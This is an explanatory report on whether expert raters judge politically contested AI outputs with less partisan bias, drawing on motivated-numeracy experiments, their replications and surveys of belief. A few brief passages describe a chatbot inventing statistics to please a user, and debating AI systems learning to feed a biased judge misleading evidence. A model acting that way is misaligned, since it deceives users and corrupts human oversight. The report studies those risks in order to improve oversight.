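# Whether expert raters are less biased overseers of AI on politically charged questions

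## What is being asked: experts, bias and the human judgments behind AI systems

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots rely on people to judge what the systems write. Some of those judgments concern factual questions that divide people along political lines, such as whether a gun law reduced crime or whether immigration lowered wages. A company can give this work to members of the public, or it can look for people with some kind of expertise in the hope that their politics will interfere less. Whether that hope is justified depends on what "expert" and "bias" mean, and on the job the person has to do.

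A rater might have to mark which of two chatbot replies is more accurate. The user has asked whether laws that require a permit to buy a gun reduce homicides. According to the first reply, researchers have found some evidence that they do, but it is incomplete. According to the second, the laws make no difference.

The first reply is closer to the research. RAND (2026), a US research organisation, drew on 207 studies for the final edition of its decade-long review of gun policy. It reported increased confidence that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides, but added that rigorous research is still lacking in many areas. The rater has probably never read that review, and has only a few minutes, a rough memory of the public argument and quite possibly an opinion about guns. The first reply is congenial to a supporter of gun control, meaning that it fits their political side, and uncongenial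 to an opponent.

### Three jobs for a human judge

The rater in this example is an annotator, a person who grades or compares AI outputs. Engineers use records of which answers annotators judged better, called preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that scores new answers roughly as the raters would have. They then use those scores to train the chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as one part of a longer process, which also includes training on tasks whose answers a program can verify. No program can verify a summary of the gun literature, so training on such tasks depends more on raters' opinions. Sometimes an AI model does the grading instead, as in the test of about 500 political prompts described in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), but OpenAI staff still wrote the grading instructions and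 the reference answers.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The systems train to win, so they learn to produce whatever persuades the judge. In the gun example, one would argue that permit laws lower homicides and the other that they do not, and each could attack the studies its opponent cited. The judge need not know the literature beforehand. Irving and Askell hope that a competent judge can check arguments that the judge could never have come up with alone. They also warn that a judge with strong confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence for the favoured side, and that the debaters would then learn to supply it. Their intuition is that debate works with judges above some threshold of ability and fails with judges below it. If they are right, a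 poor choice of judge probably does more damage in debate than in plain annotation.

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make an AI system fail. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes outside testers who write prompts, record the responses and grade how serious each problem is. On gun policy, for example, a red-teamer might use angry or leading questions to see whether the chatbot invents a statistic to please the person asking. A tester's politics can affect which prompts they think of trying and which responses they recognise as failures. A red-teamer's blind spot is harder to correct than an annotator's, because a colleague can re-mark an answer the annotator got wrong but has nothing to review if the red-teamer never wrote the prompt.

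### Questions of fact and questions of value

A contested empirical claim is a factual claim that evidence can in principle settle but that people disagree about along political lines. An example is "Permit laws reduce homicides." Evidence alone can't settle whether the state should require permits, because a person can accept every finding about homicide and still reject the law as an infringement of a right. RAND makes the same distinction in *The Science of Gun Policy*. It says good gun policy depends on the law and constitutional rights, the interests of various groups and the likely effects of each measure, and it set out to provide information only about the effects.

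To measure bias, researchers need a correct answer to compare a rater's judgment with. If two raters disagree about whether a permit requirement violates a right, their ratings reflect their politics, but nobody can count either rating as an error. Similarly, Irving and Askell argue that debate experiments have to start with questions whose answers the researchers already know, because otherwise the researchers cannot tell whether the judge picked the honest side.

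Irving and Askell point out that when a developer asks people whether an output is better or worse, their answers mix facts with values. A rater may prefer the reply that treats gun owners with more respect, and that preference is not a mistake. OpenAI counts one-sided framing and selective evidence in a reply as political bias even when the individual facts are correct, and a tally of right and wrong answers would miss both.

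Some factual questions are also open. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its chatbot Claude to be factually accurate on politically sensitive topics and to present several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. An accurate reply to an open question states the uncertainty. A third reply to the gun question, claiming proof that permit laws save lives, would be wrong too, even if supporters of gun control welcomed it.

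Bias can't be measured until someone decides what the correct answer is, and on gun policy that person is usually an expert. This complicates comparisons between experts and everyone else, because if a panel of criminologists writes the answer key, other criminologists will tend to match it, whether or not the panel was biased. Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing data whose correct interpretation follows from arithmetic, but the task then looks less like the ones real raters face.

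### Four meanings of "expert"

An expert rater is a person whom a company chooses to judge AI outputs because of some qualification; a lay rater is one whom it chooses without any. At least four different qualifications go by the name of expertise:

- reasoning skill, which psychologists measure with short tests, for instance of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers;
- formal education, such as a university degree;
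- subject knowledge, such as a criminologist's familiarity with studies of gun laws;
- professional training in the very judgment required, such as a fact-checker's practice in comparing claims with sources.

An engineer may score near the top of a numeracy test without ever having read a study of gun laws, and so may not know, among other things, what researchers compared with what. In *Guns in Public*, the Rockefeller Institute explains that most earlier research on concealed-carry laws grouped together states that must issue a permit to any qualified applicant and states that require no permit at all. Those researchers generally found that looser laws increase violent crime. The smaller number who had looked at permitless carry more directly had found null or mixed effects. A rater who knows this, unlike one who is only good with numbers, can see that a chatbot's sentence about "concealed-carry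 laws" may be well supported for the combined category but much less so for permitless carry.

A court judge, by contrast, may know no criminology but has years of practice in ruling on evidence while setting personal sympathies aside. The judge may or may not do the same outside the courtroom, when comparing two chatbot replies.

For these reasons, a finding about one kind of expert may not hold for another. If numerate members of the public turned out to read gun data in a partisan way, a company would have reason to hesitate before selecting annotators by a numeracy test. It would learn much less about criminologists, who already know the studies and whose colleagues check their work, or about fact-checkers, who follow a routine. Irving and Askell warn that subject expertise may be quite different from what makes a good judge of debate, and they leave open whether a person who judges arguments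 well in one subject will do so in another. Ahmad and colleagues likewise list professional background and education level as separate characteristics to consider when assembling a red team.

### Accuracy, partisan gap and pool lean

A rater's accuracy is the share of items they get right. Their partisan gap is their accuracy when the correct answer is politically congenial to them minus their accuracy when it is uncongenial. Three imaginary raters, each judging equal numbers of congenial and uncongenial items, show that accuracy and the partisan gap can vary independently.

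| Rater | Right when the correct answer is congenial | Right when it is uncongenial | Accuracy | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| B | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points |
| C | 95% | 75% | 85% | 20 points |

A and B make the same number of mistakes, but B's mostly favour one side. C has the same partisan gap as B and is still the most accurate of the three. A company that hires C instead of A gets fewer errors overall but also a 20-point partisan gap, where A had none. C is five points worse than A on uncongenial items, so if the correct answer were uncongenial more than three quarters of the time, A would be more accurate overall.

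Psychologists who study misinformation make a similar distinction. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between truth sensitivity, the ability to tell true information from false, and myside bias, a tendency to accept information more readily when it fits one's views, whether or not it is true. It treats a general readiness to believe things as a third factor. The paper uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no judgments from uncertain evidence.

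In a simple version of that theory, accuracy is Φ(s + t) when the correct answer is congenial and Φ(s − t) when it is uncongenial. Here s stands for how clearly the rater sees the truth, t for the tilt towards the rater's own side, and Φ for the cumulative normal curve, which turns a score into a probability. With t fixed at 0.5, a rater with s = 0.5 is right 84% of the time when the correct answer is congenial and 50% when it is uncongenial, a gap of 34 points. A rater with s = 1.5 is right 98% and 84% of the time, a gap of 14 points. So a smaller gap among experts could mean that they are less tilted, or only that they see the truth more clearly. The distinction matters to anyone trying to explain the gap, though it may not matter to a company choosing raters.

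Pool lean is the average political direction of a group of raters, and it depends on whom the company recruits. Suppose every recruit is like C. If half come from each political side, the group averages 85% whichever side the correct answer suits. If 80% are on the left, the group averages 91% when the correct answer suits the left and 79% when it suits the right. This 12-point gap is the individual gap of 20 points multiplied by the difference between the two sides' shares (0.8 − 0.2). A group of raters like A could all be on the left and have no gap on factual items. On questions of value, pool lean can shape the ratings even if no rater misreads any evidence.

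A skill test or degree requirement can unintentionally shift the political lean of a rater pool if the people who qualify come disproportionately from one side. Irving and Askell similarly ask for careful scrutiny of any filter for good judges, because the filter could itself bias who gets to judge.

### Two opening intuitions

The first argument for expert raters is that they know more and so make fewer mistakes. Someone who knows the research on guns does not have to guess, and political leanings affect people's answers most when they are guessing. On this view, expertise should both raise accuracy and narrow the partisan gap. Professional training should have the same effects, at least where colleagues or appeals courts catch a person's mistakes and make them embarrassing.

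The argument against expert raters being less biased is that reasoning skill can also help people defend what they already believe. Someone who understands statistics is better at finding flaws in a study whose result they dislike, and studies of gun laws nearly always have flaws. The same person may overlook equally serious flaws in a study whose result they like. Psychologists use the term identity-protective reasoning for judging evidence in a way that preserves the beliefs that mark someone as a member of their group. Motivated numeracy is the hypothesis that more numerate people show a larger partisan gap because they use their skill selectively.

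Both intuitions could be right. An expert could resemble C and a lay rater A, in which case the expert is more accurate overall and also more partisan. Whether the expert is the better choice depends on how skill affects accuracy on uncongenial items. If skill improves accuracy on those items, but by less than on congenial ones, the gap between the two widens and the expert is still the better rater on both. If skill reduces accuracy on uncongenial items, as in the step from A to C, a company that hires for skill loses accuracy on the claims its raters would rather not believe.

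## Experiments on numeracy and politically charged data

The idea of motivated numeracy owes much of its influence to one experiment, which Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) described in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They asked 1,111 American adults to each interpret a small table of numbers. They had invented the data, so no expert had to supply the right answer. They reported that the partisan gap was widest among the most numerate participants. Many other researchers have since repeated the experiment and usually find a partisan gap, but rarely find that it grows with numeracy.

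### The skin cream and the gun ban

YouGov, a polling company, recruited a varied national sample in spring 2013. Participants reported their party and ideology, which the researchers combined into a single left–right score. Participants also took a nine-question numeracy test, with an average score of 3.7. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of a problem.

Two of the versions described a trial of a new skin cream. Some patients with rashes used the cream and others did not, and after two weeks the experimenters counted how many in each group had got worse or better.

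| | Rash got worse | Rash got better |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better than those who didn't, or more likely to get worse.

The two groups differ in size, so comparing the raw counts is misleading. The rash got worse for 74.8% of the 298 people who used the cream (223 + 75) and for 83.6% of the 128 who did not (107 + 21). Rashes got worse less often with the cream, so the correct answer is that the cream helped.

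Kahan and colleagues picked the numbers so that two shortcuts would both lead to the wrong answer, that the cream does harm. The first is to read only the top row, see that 223 is far more than 75, and ignore what happened to people without the cream. The second is to read down the first column, see that 223 is more than 107, and ignore the fact that the cream group was more than twice as large.

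The other two versions used the same four numbers for gun policy. The rows stood for cities that had recently banned private citizens from carrying concealed handguns in public and cities with no such ban. The columns gave the number of cities where crime rose or fell in the next year. With the numbers arranged as above, crime rose in 74.8% of the cities with a ban and 83.6% of the cities without one, so the cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall. That answer fits the views of most liberals. Swapping the two column headings keeps the arithmetic the same but makes the opposite answer correct, which fits the views of most conservatives. The headings each participant saw were chosen at random.

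### A gap that grew with numeracy

The problem was hard. Across all four versions, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In the skin cream versions, even people in the top half of the numeracy scale were right only 48% of the time, and accuracy reached 75% only in the top tenth. In the gun versions, the top tenth were right 57% of the time.

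Politics made no meaningful difference to answers about the skin cream, but it did to answers about guns. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people with three correct answers on the numeracy test to people with seven. They did this for a typical "liberal Democrat" and a typical "conservative Republican", each one standard deviation from the political middle of the sample. The table gives the estimated gain in accuracy on the gun problem from higher numeracy, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

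| | Correct answer congenial | Correct answer uncongenial |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | +32 (±20) | +11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republican | +21 (±16) | +3 (±16) |

Numeracy helped people on both sides find the correct answer when it fit their politics, but when it conflicted with their politics, the estimated gains were too small to distinguish from zero. As a result, the average partisan gap was 25 points among the less numerate and 45 points among the more numerate, a difference of 20 points (±16).

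Both figures in the right-hand column are above zero, so they do not suggest that skill makes people worse at uncongenial items. The margins of error are wide enough, though, that a loss is still possible. Taken at face value, the original experiment suggests that a company hiring for numeracy would get more accurate raters with a wider partisan gap, and that these raters would be no less accurate on answers they dislike.

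The researchers also found, though they had not predicted it, that a participant of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the data showed crime rising under the ban than when they showed it falling. Kahan and colleagues suspect that many people of all political outlooks expected a gun ban to fail. If so, people's existing beliefs about guns affected their answers in a way that party alone doesn't explain.

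### The authors' explanation

Before the experiment, Kahan and colleagues predicted that the political divide over scientific evidence would shrink as numeracy rises if people divide because they do not understand the evidence. They predicted it would grow if the cause is identity-protective reasoning, since numerate people are better equipped for it.

The second prediction depends on what people stand to gain and lose. One citizen's mistaken belief about gun bans has almost no effect on crime. But someone who disagrees with friends and colleagues about guns can lose trust, reputation or even work. Kahan and colleagues therefore regard it as rational for an individual to read the evidence as their group does, even though it is bad for a democracy when everyone does so.

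They argue that a participant in the experiment first glances at the table and gets the shortcut answer. If that answer is congenial, the participant stops there and gets the problem wrong, whether numerate or not. If it is uncongenial, the participant looks for another reading, and only a numerate person is likely to find it. Less numerate participants did poorly even when the correct answer was congenial. This gives the account some support, because it would be odd if people had simply picked the answer their side prefers without looking at the numbers.

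*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical critique, objects that this mechanism involves "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". On this account, numerate partisans do the arithmetic correctly when they keep reasoning, but they sometimes stop too early because they like their first answer. This fault would be fairly manageable in an annotator, because a company could require a written calculation for every item, even when the answer seems obvious.

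### Why the result is hard to confirm

The claim that numeracy widens the partisan gap means that the effect of an answer being politically congenial depends on a person's numeracy. Statisticians call this an interaction. It is a difference between two differences, and estimating it takes a lot of data.

Suppose that N people each answer one political item. Half of them are numerate, and half of each group get an item whose correct answer is congenial. If accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the whole sample's partisan gap is about 2/√N. To test whether the numerate have a larger gap, a researcher has to subtract one group's gap from the other's. Each gap comes from half the people, and the errors in both add to the uncertainty, so the margin doubles to about 4/√N.

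If half of the original 1,111 participants saw the gun problem, N is about 555 and the margin of error is about 17 points, close to the 16 points that Kahan and colleagues obtained from their more elaborate model. The interval around their 20-point estimate therefore barely excludes zero. The true difference could be much smaller, and a replication of the same size could easily fail to detect it. Halving the margin requires four times as many people.

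### The replications

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, gave 76 undergraduates at Brown University nine problems each, on subjects that included gun control, police training and affirmative action. The students did better when the correct answer suited their politics, but this gap was no larger among the more numerate students. This is weak evidence against the original finding, because the main analysis covered only 55 students and nearly all the participants were liberal. Ballarini and Sloman acknowledged that the sample may have been too small. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, used the study as an example of how replication can go wrong.

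Researchers in other countries replaced guns with topics that divide people there. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) tested 746 people, most of them British, and gave about half of them a table showing whether a stricter entry policy had made recent immigrants more or less radical. Participants did worse when the answer ran against their political outlook, but the researchers found no sign that numeracy changed this. They had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money. For the immigration group, the rule above gives a margin of about 21 points, so they could have missed an effect as large as the original one. They also asked everyone to spend ten minutes researching the topic online first, with no comparison group that skipped this step.

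Lind and colleagues (2022) studied 1,015 participants, using the effects of refugee intake as the political topic. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants were right 69.3% of the time when the answer fitted their beliefs and 50.5% when it did not. Lind and colleagues did not find that this gap of about 19 points was larger among numerate people.

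Persson and colleagues ran a much bigger test with 3,000 participants, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), and found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy. They preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found the same result with 1,000 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In an unplanned second analysis, they grouped participants by their prior beliefs about gun control or skin creams instead of by politics. This time, the more numerate did show a larger gap. However, they showed it on the skin cream as well, where no political identity was at stake, so prior beliefs may explain the pattern better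 than party loyalty does.

In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire and colleagues gave 1,114 participants tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, among other topics. Differences between Democrats and Republicans were small and statistically insignificant in every scenario, which left no clear partisan gap for numeracy to widen. Americans argued bitterly over several of these subjects during the pandemic, so public controversy alone does not guarantee a gap on this kind of task.

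The clearest successful independent replication came from Australia. Connor and colleagues report that Nurse and Grant tested 504 Australians, using human-caused climate change as the political topic, and found the original pattern. With so few people, though, their estimate can hardly be more precise than the original one.

Reviewers disagree about how often the motivated numeracy effect has been replicated, partly because they use the name for different findings. In 2020 Connor and colleagues listed four successful replications, three of them American, and described their own result as reproducing "the motivated numeracy effect". They meant that people read political data in a partisan way, and had not found that numerate people do so more. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted a replication as successful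 only if the partisan gap grew with numeracy. They listed one success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results, including that of Persson and colleagues. The second count is the relevant one for a company considering a numeracy test for its raters.

### The reply about samples, and a test of it

Kahan and Peters defended the original finding in a 2017 paper, *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" Are Greatly Exaggerated*. They also reported their own successful replication with 1,596 people. According to Stagnaro and colleagues, Kahan and Peters argued that an experiment needs a large sample that reflects ordinary Americans, and that the failed replications may have resulted from small convenience samples. These samples consist of whoever is easy to reach, such as a professor's students or people who do online tasks for money.

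The objection is reasonable, because a study needs enough innumerate people to compare with numerate ones and enough conservatives to measure a conservative gap. In Ballarini and Sloman's sample, only 5% leaned Republican. Yu and Opfer's Mechanical Turk workers averaged 4.7 on a nine-question numeracy test, while Kahan's participants had averaged 3.7 on a similar test. But companies often recruit annotators through online marketplaces too, so an effect that appears in the general population but disappears among online workers would matter less for choosing annotators, even if it mattered a good deal for democracy.

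Stagnaro and colleagues designed their preregistered experiment to meet the objection. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel that randomly selects households from a national list instead of relying on volunteers, and checked with one of the original authors that it was representative enough. In January 2022, 2,355 members took part, about twice as many as in the original experiment. The researchers assigned each participant to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They used the same four numbers in the table as before and again randomised which answer was correct.

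Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their political side. This gap hardly changed when the researchers accounted for what participants already believed about the topic. More numerate participants were also more accurate. In the researchers' model, each step up the numeracy scale raised the chance of a correct answer by 11.1 points when that answer suited participants' political side and by 11.0 points when it went against it.

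The interaction was 0.002 (P = 0.94), so the gap grew by a fifth of a percentage point per step. By the rough rule given earlier, comparing the gap in the more numerate half of a sample this size with the gap in the less numerate half has a margin of about 8 points, against 17 for the original experiment. An increase of 20 points should therefore have been visible.

The result for guns, the original topic, went in the opposite direction from Kahan's. The gap was 19.2 points among participants below the median in numeracy and 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero, among those above it. This does not establish that numeracy removes bias about guns, because only about 470 people saw each topic and the interaction for guns was not statistically significant (P = 0.089). The taxation result leaned in Kahan's direction with similar uncertainty (P = 0.069). Some scatter is expected across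 five topics, and the pooled result deserves much more weight than either of these.

Most people score near 50% on this task. The normal curve in the first section's model of accuracy is almost straight there, so a constant gap implies a roughly constant tilt. Apparently, the numerate participants in Stagnaro's sample were better at identifying the correct answer but leaned towards their own side about as much as everyone else.

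### Making the data easier to read

If people rely on their politics when a table is hard to read, a clearer table should reduce their bias. Researchers have tried several ways of making tables clearer, with mixed results.

An early American attempt used easier numbers, such as rows of 20 against 10 and 15 against 15, compared with 25 against 7 and 32 against 18 in a hard version. According to Gustafsson and colleagues, participants solved more of the easy problems, but the bias shrank only slightly. They point out that even with easy numbers, participants have to realise that the task calls for proportions and then work them out.

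Gustafsson and colleagues ran two experiments, each with about 1,000 British residents. The political topic was whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that adopted more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms. They measured political outlook with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which combines conservatism, traditionalism and respect for authority, and compared the people at its two ends. Everyone answered the problem twice, the second time with help.

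In the first experiment, the help was a worked calculation below the table. It showed, for example, that support had risen in 181 of the 242 towns with new rules, or 75%, and in 87 of the 104 towns with unchanged rules, or 84%. Across all the problems, accuracy rose from 53% to 63%. Political bias decreased slightly, but too little to distinguish from no change. The researchers suspect that many participants skipped the text.

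In the second experiment they put the percentages inside the table, next to the counts. The results for the prayer-room problem were as follows.

| Participants | Table shown | Right when congenial | Right when uncongenial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism | Counts only | 64.1% | 31.1% | 33.0 points |
| High authoritarianism | With percentages | 64.1% | 62.2% | 1.9 points |
| Low authoritarianism | Counts only | 65.8% | 46.9% | 18.9 points |
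| Low authoritarianism | With percentages | 86.8% | 73.5% | 13.3 points |

The gap almost disappeared in the first group and narrowed in the second. Participants in the first experiment had also received the percentages, but in a paragraph they had to read and apply. With the percentages in the cells, one of the two earlier shortcuts now gives the right answer, because anyone who glances down the first column compares 75% with 84%.

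Only 171 people from the two ends of the scale saw the prayer-room table in the second experiment, and no comparison group answered twice without help, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Even so, the change among highly authoritarian participants was large, and it came entirely from cases where the correct answer conflicted with their views.

In the same experiments, highly numerate participants were less accurate when the problem was political. In the first, they were right 88.5% of the time on the skin cream problem and 68.3% on the prayer room problem. In the second, the figures were 85.4% and 75.4%. The least numerate stayed between 40% and 47% on both topics. The highly numerate had more accuracy to lose, and they remained well ahead despite the drop. Gustafsson and colleagues did not find that highly numerate participants were more biased towards their own side.

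Yu and Opfer drew each row of the table as a line of the same length, part green and part red, so that participants could compare proportions by eye. Accuracy was 56% with the lines and 43% with the table. The lines helped as much with skin cream as with guns, which suggests that they made the problem easier without specifically reducing political bias.

Ballarini and Sloman tested a different kind of help, which put students in a position like that of a debate judge. Before answering, some students had to choose among written interpretations of the data, which included both the shortcuts and the correct comparison of ratios. Numerate students who did this were 68% accurate, against 43% for those who answered directly, and their partisan gap was 3 points instead of 25. Among less numerate students, the gap was also smaller (11 points instead of 26), but accuracy was lower too (13% instead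 of 28%). With so few students this is only suggestive, but it fits Irving and Askell's intuition about a threshold of ability for debate judges.

### From one table to a paid rater

In most of these experiments, each participant solved one political problem, or the same one twice. That is enough to estimate a group's average gap in accuracy between congenial and uncongenial problems, but not an individual's. To tell whether a particular annotator had a 20-point gap or none, a company would need many items from that person. If half the items were congenial and overall accuracy was near 80%, it would take about 250 to measure the gap to within 10 points either way. A numeracy score could not replace this testing, because it did not predict the gap in the best sample.

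Numeracy predicted accuracy, including on uncongenial answers, so an employer has some reason to use a numeracy test to choose raters who will check statistical claims. Based on the evidence from Stagnaro and colleagues, selecting raters this way should raise accuracy about equally on congenial and uncongenial items and leave the partisan gap largely unchanged. Supplying the relevant percentages with each item may reduce the gap more, and it is cheaper than recruiting different people.

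Pay and supervision could make annotators behave differently from the participants in these experiments. Yu and Opfer paid each participant one dollar for about ten minutes, and Gustafsson and colleagues paid £1.50. Gustafsson and colleagues observe that a wrong answer in such a study probably has no consequences for the person who gives it, a condition that Kahan's explanation also depends on. If an employer checks a sample of ratings and stops sending work to people who fail, annotators have a reason to do the calculation even when they like their first answer. Those who are paid by the item and rarely checked have a reason to hurry, and may behave much like the participants.

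The task also differs from annotation in how people should use their knowledge. Participants were supposed to report what an invented table showed and ignore everything else they knew about guns or immigration, so a person who answered from memory of the real research could be marked wrong. A rater judging whether a chatbot's claim about gun laws is true should draw on everything they know.

For this reason the experiments are informative about reasoning skill but provide very little evidence about subject knowledge or professional training. A criminologist would notice two problems with the gun table that have no effect on the scoring. The cities had chosen for themselves whether to ban concealed handguns, so they may have differed in other ways that affect crime. And the difference between 74.8% and 83.6% is right at the border of statistical significance, since with this many cities chance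 alone would produce one at least that large about 5% of the time. A good chatbot summary of such a study would mention both problems, and a good rater would mark it down if it didn't. Kahan's participants couldn't raise either problem, because they could answer only that cities with a ban were more likely to have a decrease in crime, or more likely to have an increase.

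## Surveys of belief among the educated, and two explanations

In surveys of belief, researchers ask people what they think is true, for instance whether humans are causing climate change. Respondents can draw on everything they have read, heard and learned at school, whereas an experiment with an invented table tests how they handle numbers, and prior knowledge doesn't help. In some well-known American surveys, the people with the most education or scientific knowledge disagreed the most. Later surveys, including a large one from 2026, complicate that finding, and psychologists disagree about what causes it.

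### American surveys in which knowledge goes with disagreement

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reported a survey of 1,540 American adults, five years before the gun experiment was published. Respondents rated how much risk climate change poses, from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme). They also took a test that combined basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, with 14 mathematical word problems.

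The researchers grouped people by worldview instead of party. "Hierarchical individualists" accept differences in social rank and dislike collective interference in people's decisions. "Egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and more collective attention to people's needs. On average, hierarchical individualists leaned only slightly Republican and egalitarian communitarians only slightly Democratic, yet their average risk ratings were 3.15 and 7.4, respectively.

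Egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists disagreed more about climate change as test scores rose. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (r = 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (r = −0.12), where r is a correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and 0 means no linear relationship. If people disagreed because they didn't understand the science, the two groups should have come closer together as scores rose. The gap over nuclear power widened in the same way.

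Even correlations this small can noticeably widen the gap between the groups. If ratings vary about as much within each group as in the whole sample, the groups would be far apart at any level of knowledge, but the gap would grow from roughly 3.6 points among people one standard deviation below the average test score to roughly 4.9 points among people one standard deviation above it.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern on other subjects in a nationally representative American survey. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where they did the research, they covered climate change, nanotechnology, genetically modified foods, stem cells, evolution and the Big Bang. Their measures of education included respondents' highest degree and the science classes they had taken.

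On subjects including stem cells and evolution, more knowledgeable people were more likely to hold beliefs that matched their religious or political identity. This was not true of genetically modified foods, which are controversial for other reasons. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, a study of attitudes to immigration, compares the pattern to a funnel because the gap between liberals and conservatives widens as education rises.

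Shoots-Reinhard and colleagues (2021), in *Ability-Related Political Polarization in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 1,267 US residents in five waves and found wider political differences among people of higher ability. By contrast, Maguire and colleagues found almost no partisan gap in how Americans read tables about COVID-19. People can apparently disagree about a subject and still read a table about it in much the same way.

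None of these surveys measured a partisan gap, meaning a difference in accuracy between congenial and uncongenial items. A risk rating has no correct answer, since two people can expect the same amount of warming and disagree about how bad it would be. Questions about evolution do have a scientific answer, but a wider divide could still mean that knowledge helps one side a lot and the other only a little.

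### Science knowledge across 17 topics

In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres object that researchers had drawn conclusions about science in general from a few unusual topics. They asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) about 17 topics that a separate group had rated as politically divisive. Most turned out not to be very divisive. Only beliefs about global warming and about whether biological sex is strictly binary correlated above 0.2 with party or ideology in both samples.

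The table gives correlations for four of the topics, with the smaller sample first. A positive number means that Republicans, or people with more science knowledge, were closer to the position the researchers counted as scientific.

| Topic | Republican leaning | Science knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming | −0.45, −0.27 | 0.05, 0.15 |
| Evolution | −0.28, −0.16 | 0.11, 0.16 |
| Vaccine safety | −0.12, −0.18 | 0.21, 0.25 |
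| Safety of genetically modified foods | 0.03, −0.01 | 0.23, 0.18 |

Across all 17 topics, science knowledge had a correlation of about 0.36 with scientific beliefs, compared with about −0.12 for Republican leaning. Pennycook and colleagues conclude that basic science knowledge is the most consistent predictor. That is fair for the list as a whole, but on global warming, where party matters most, knowledge predicts very little. A company choosing raters for contested empirical claims should pay more attention to the top row of the table than to the bottom row.

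Pennycook and colleagues also combined three measures of thinking style into one score: problems with tempting wrong answers, openness to contrary evidence, and resistance to profound-sounding nonsense. On 12 of the 17 topics, the relationship between this score and belief differed by party. But they argue that identity-protective reasoning requires a stronger pattern, in which higher-scoring Democrats and higher-scoring Republicans each lean further towards their own party's position. In the first sample, they found no topic where this pattern was statistically significant.

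Pennycook and colleagues' test is stricter than a company needs to judge a partisan gap. If skill brings Democrats closer to the evidence and leaves Republicans where they were, the gap widens even though nobody becomes less accurate. That would be weak support for Kahan's theory, as Pennycook and colleagues say, but skilled raters would still be more divided by party than unskilled ones.

Researchers can also easily misjudge which side an answer suits. Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro-Science Beliefs*, gave the same 17 statements to 470 Americans. They planned to keep the original division between topics on which liberals were expected to be closer to the science and topics on which conservatives were, but dropped it because liberals were closer on several of the supposedly conservative topics, including the safety of vaccines and of genetically modified foods. Anyone who tests raters on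 congenial and uncongenial items has to check which side each item suits, preferably with a separate group of people.

### Education or political engagement?

Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, compared 18,281 citizens with 714 politicians in Australia, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) and rated their agreement with the statement "Climate change is mostly due to human activity" from 1 to 7.

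People on the right agreed less, but the divide was no wider among university graduates than among everyone else. The interaction between education and political orientation was almost zero (P = 0.529). This is strong evidence that having a degree has no large effect on the divide in these countries. It is weaker evidence about science literacy, which Kotz and colleagues did not test. Their yes-or-no measure of university education may also hide differences between kinds and levels of study, and the result leaves open whether the United States is different.

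Politicians were much more divided than citizens. Agreement fell with each step to the right by 0.12 points among citizens and 0.35 among politicians, or by 1.2 and 3.5 points from one end of the political scale to the other. The next table shows the estimated average agreement of people one standard deviation to the left and right of the middle of the sample.

| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
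| Citizens | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Politicians | 6.21 | 4.53 |

Left-leaning politicians were closer to the scientific consensus than left-leaning citizens, while right-leaning politicians were further from it than right-leaning citizens. Since 77% of the politicians and 23% of the citizens had been to university, someone who compared the two groups without separating education from occupation might have attributed these differences to university education.

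Politicians follow politics for a living, so the result suggests that engagement matters more than education. But politicians also answer to parties, voters and lobbyists. Kotz and colleagues warn that some may have stated a strategic position instead of their own assessment of the science. Annotators with unpublished ratings don't have this reason to follow a party line.

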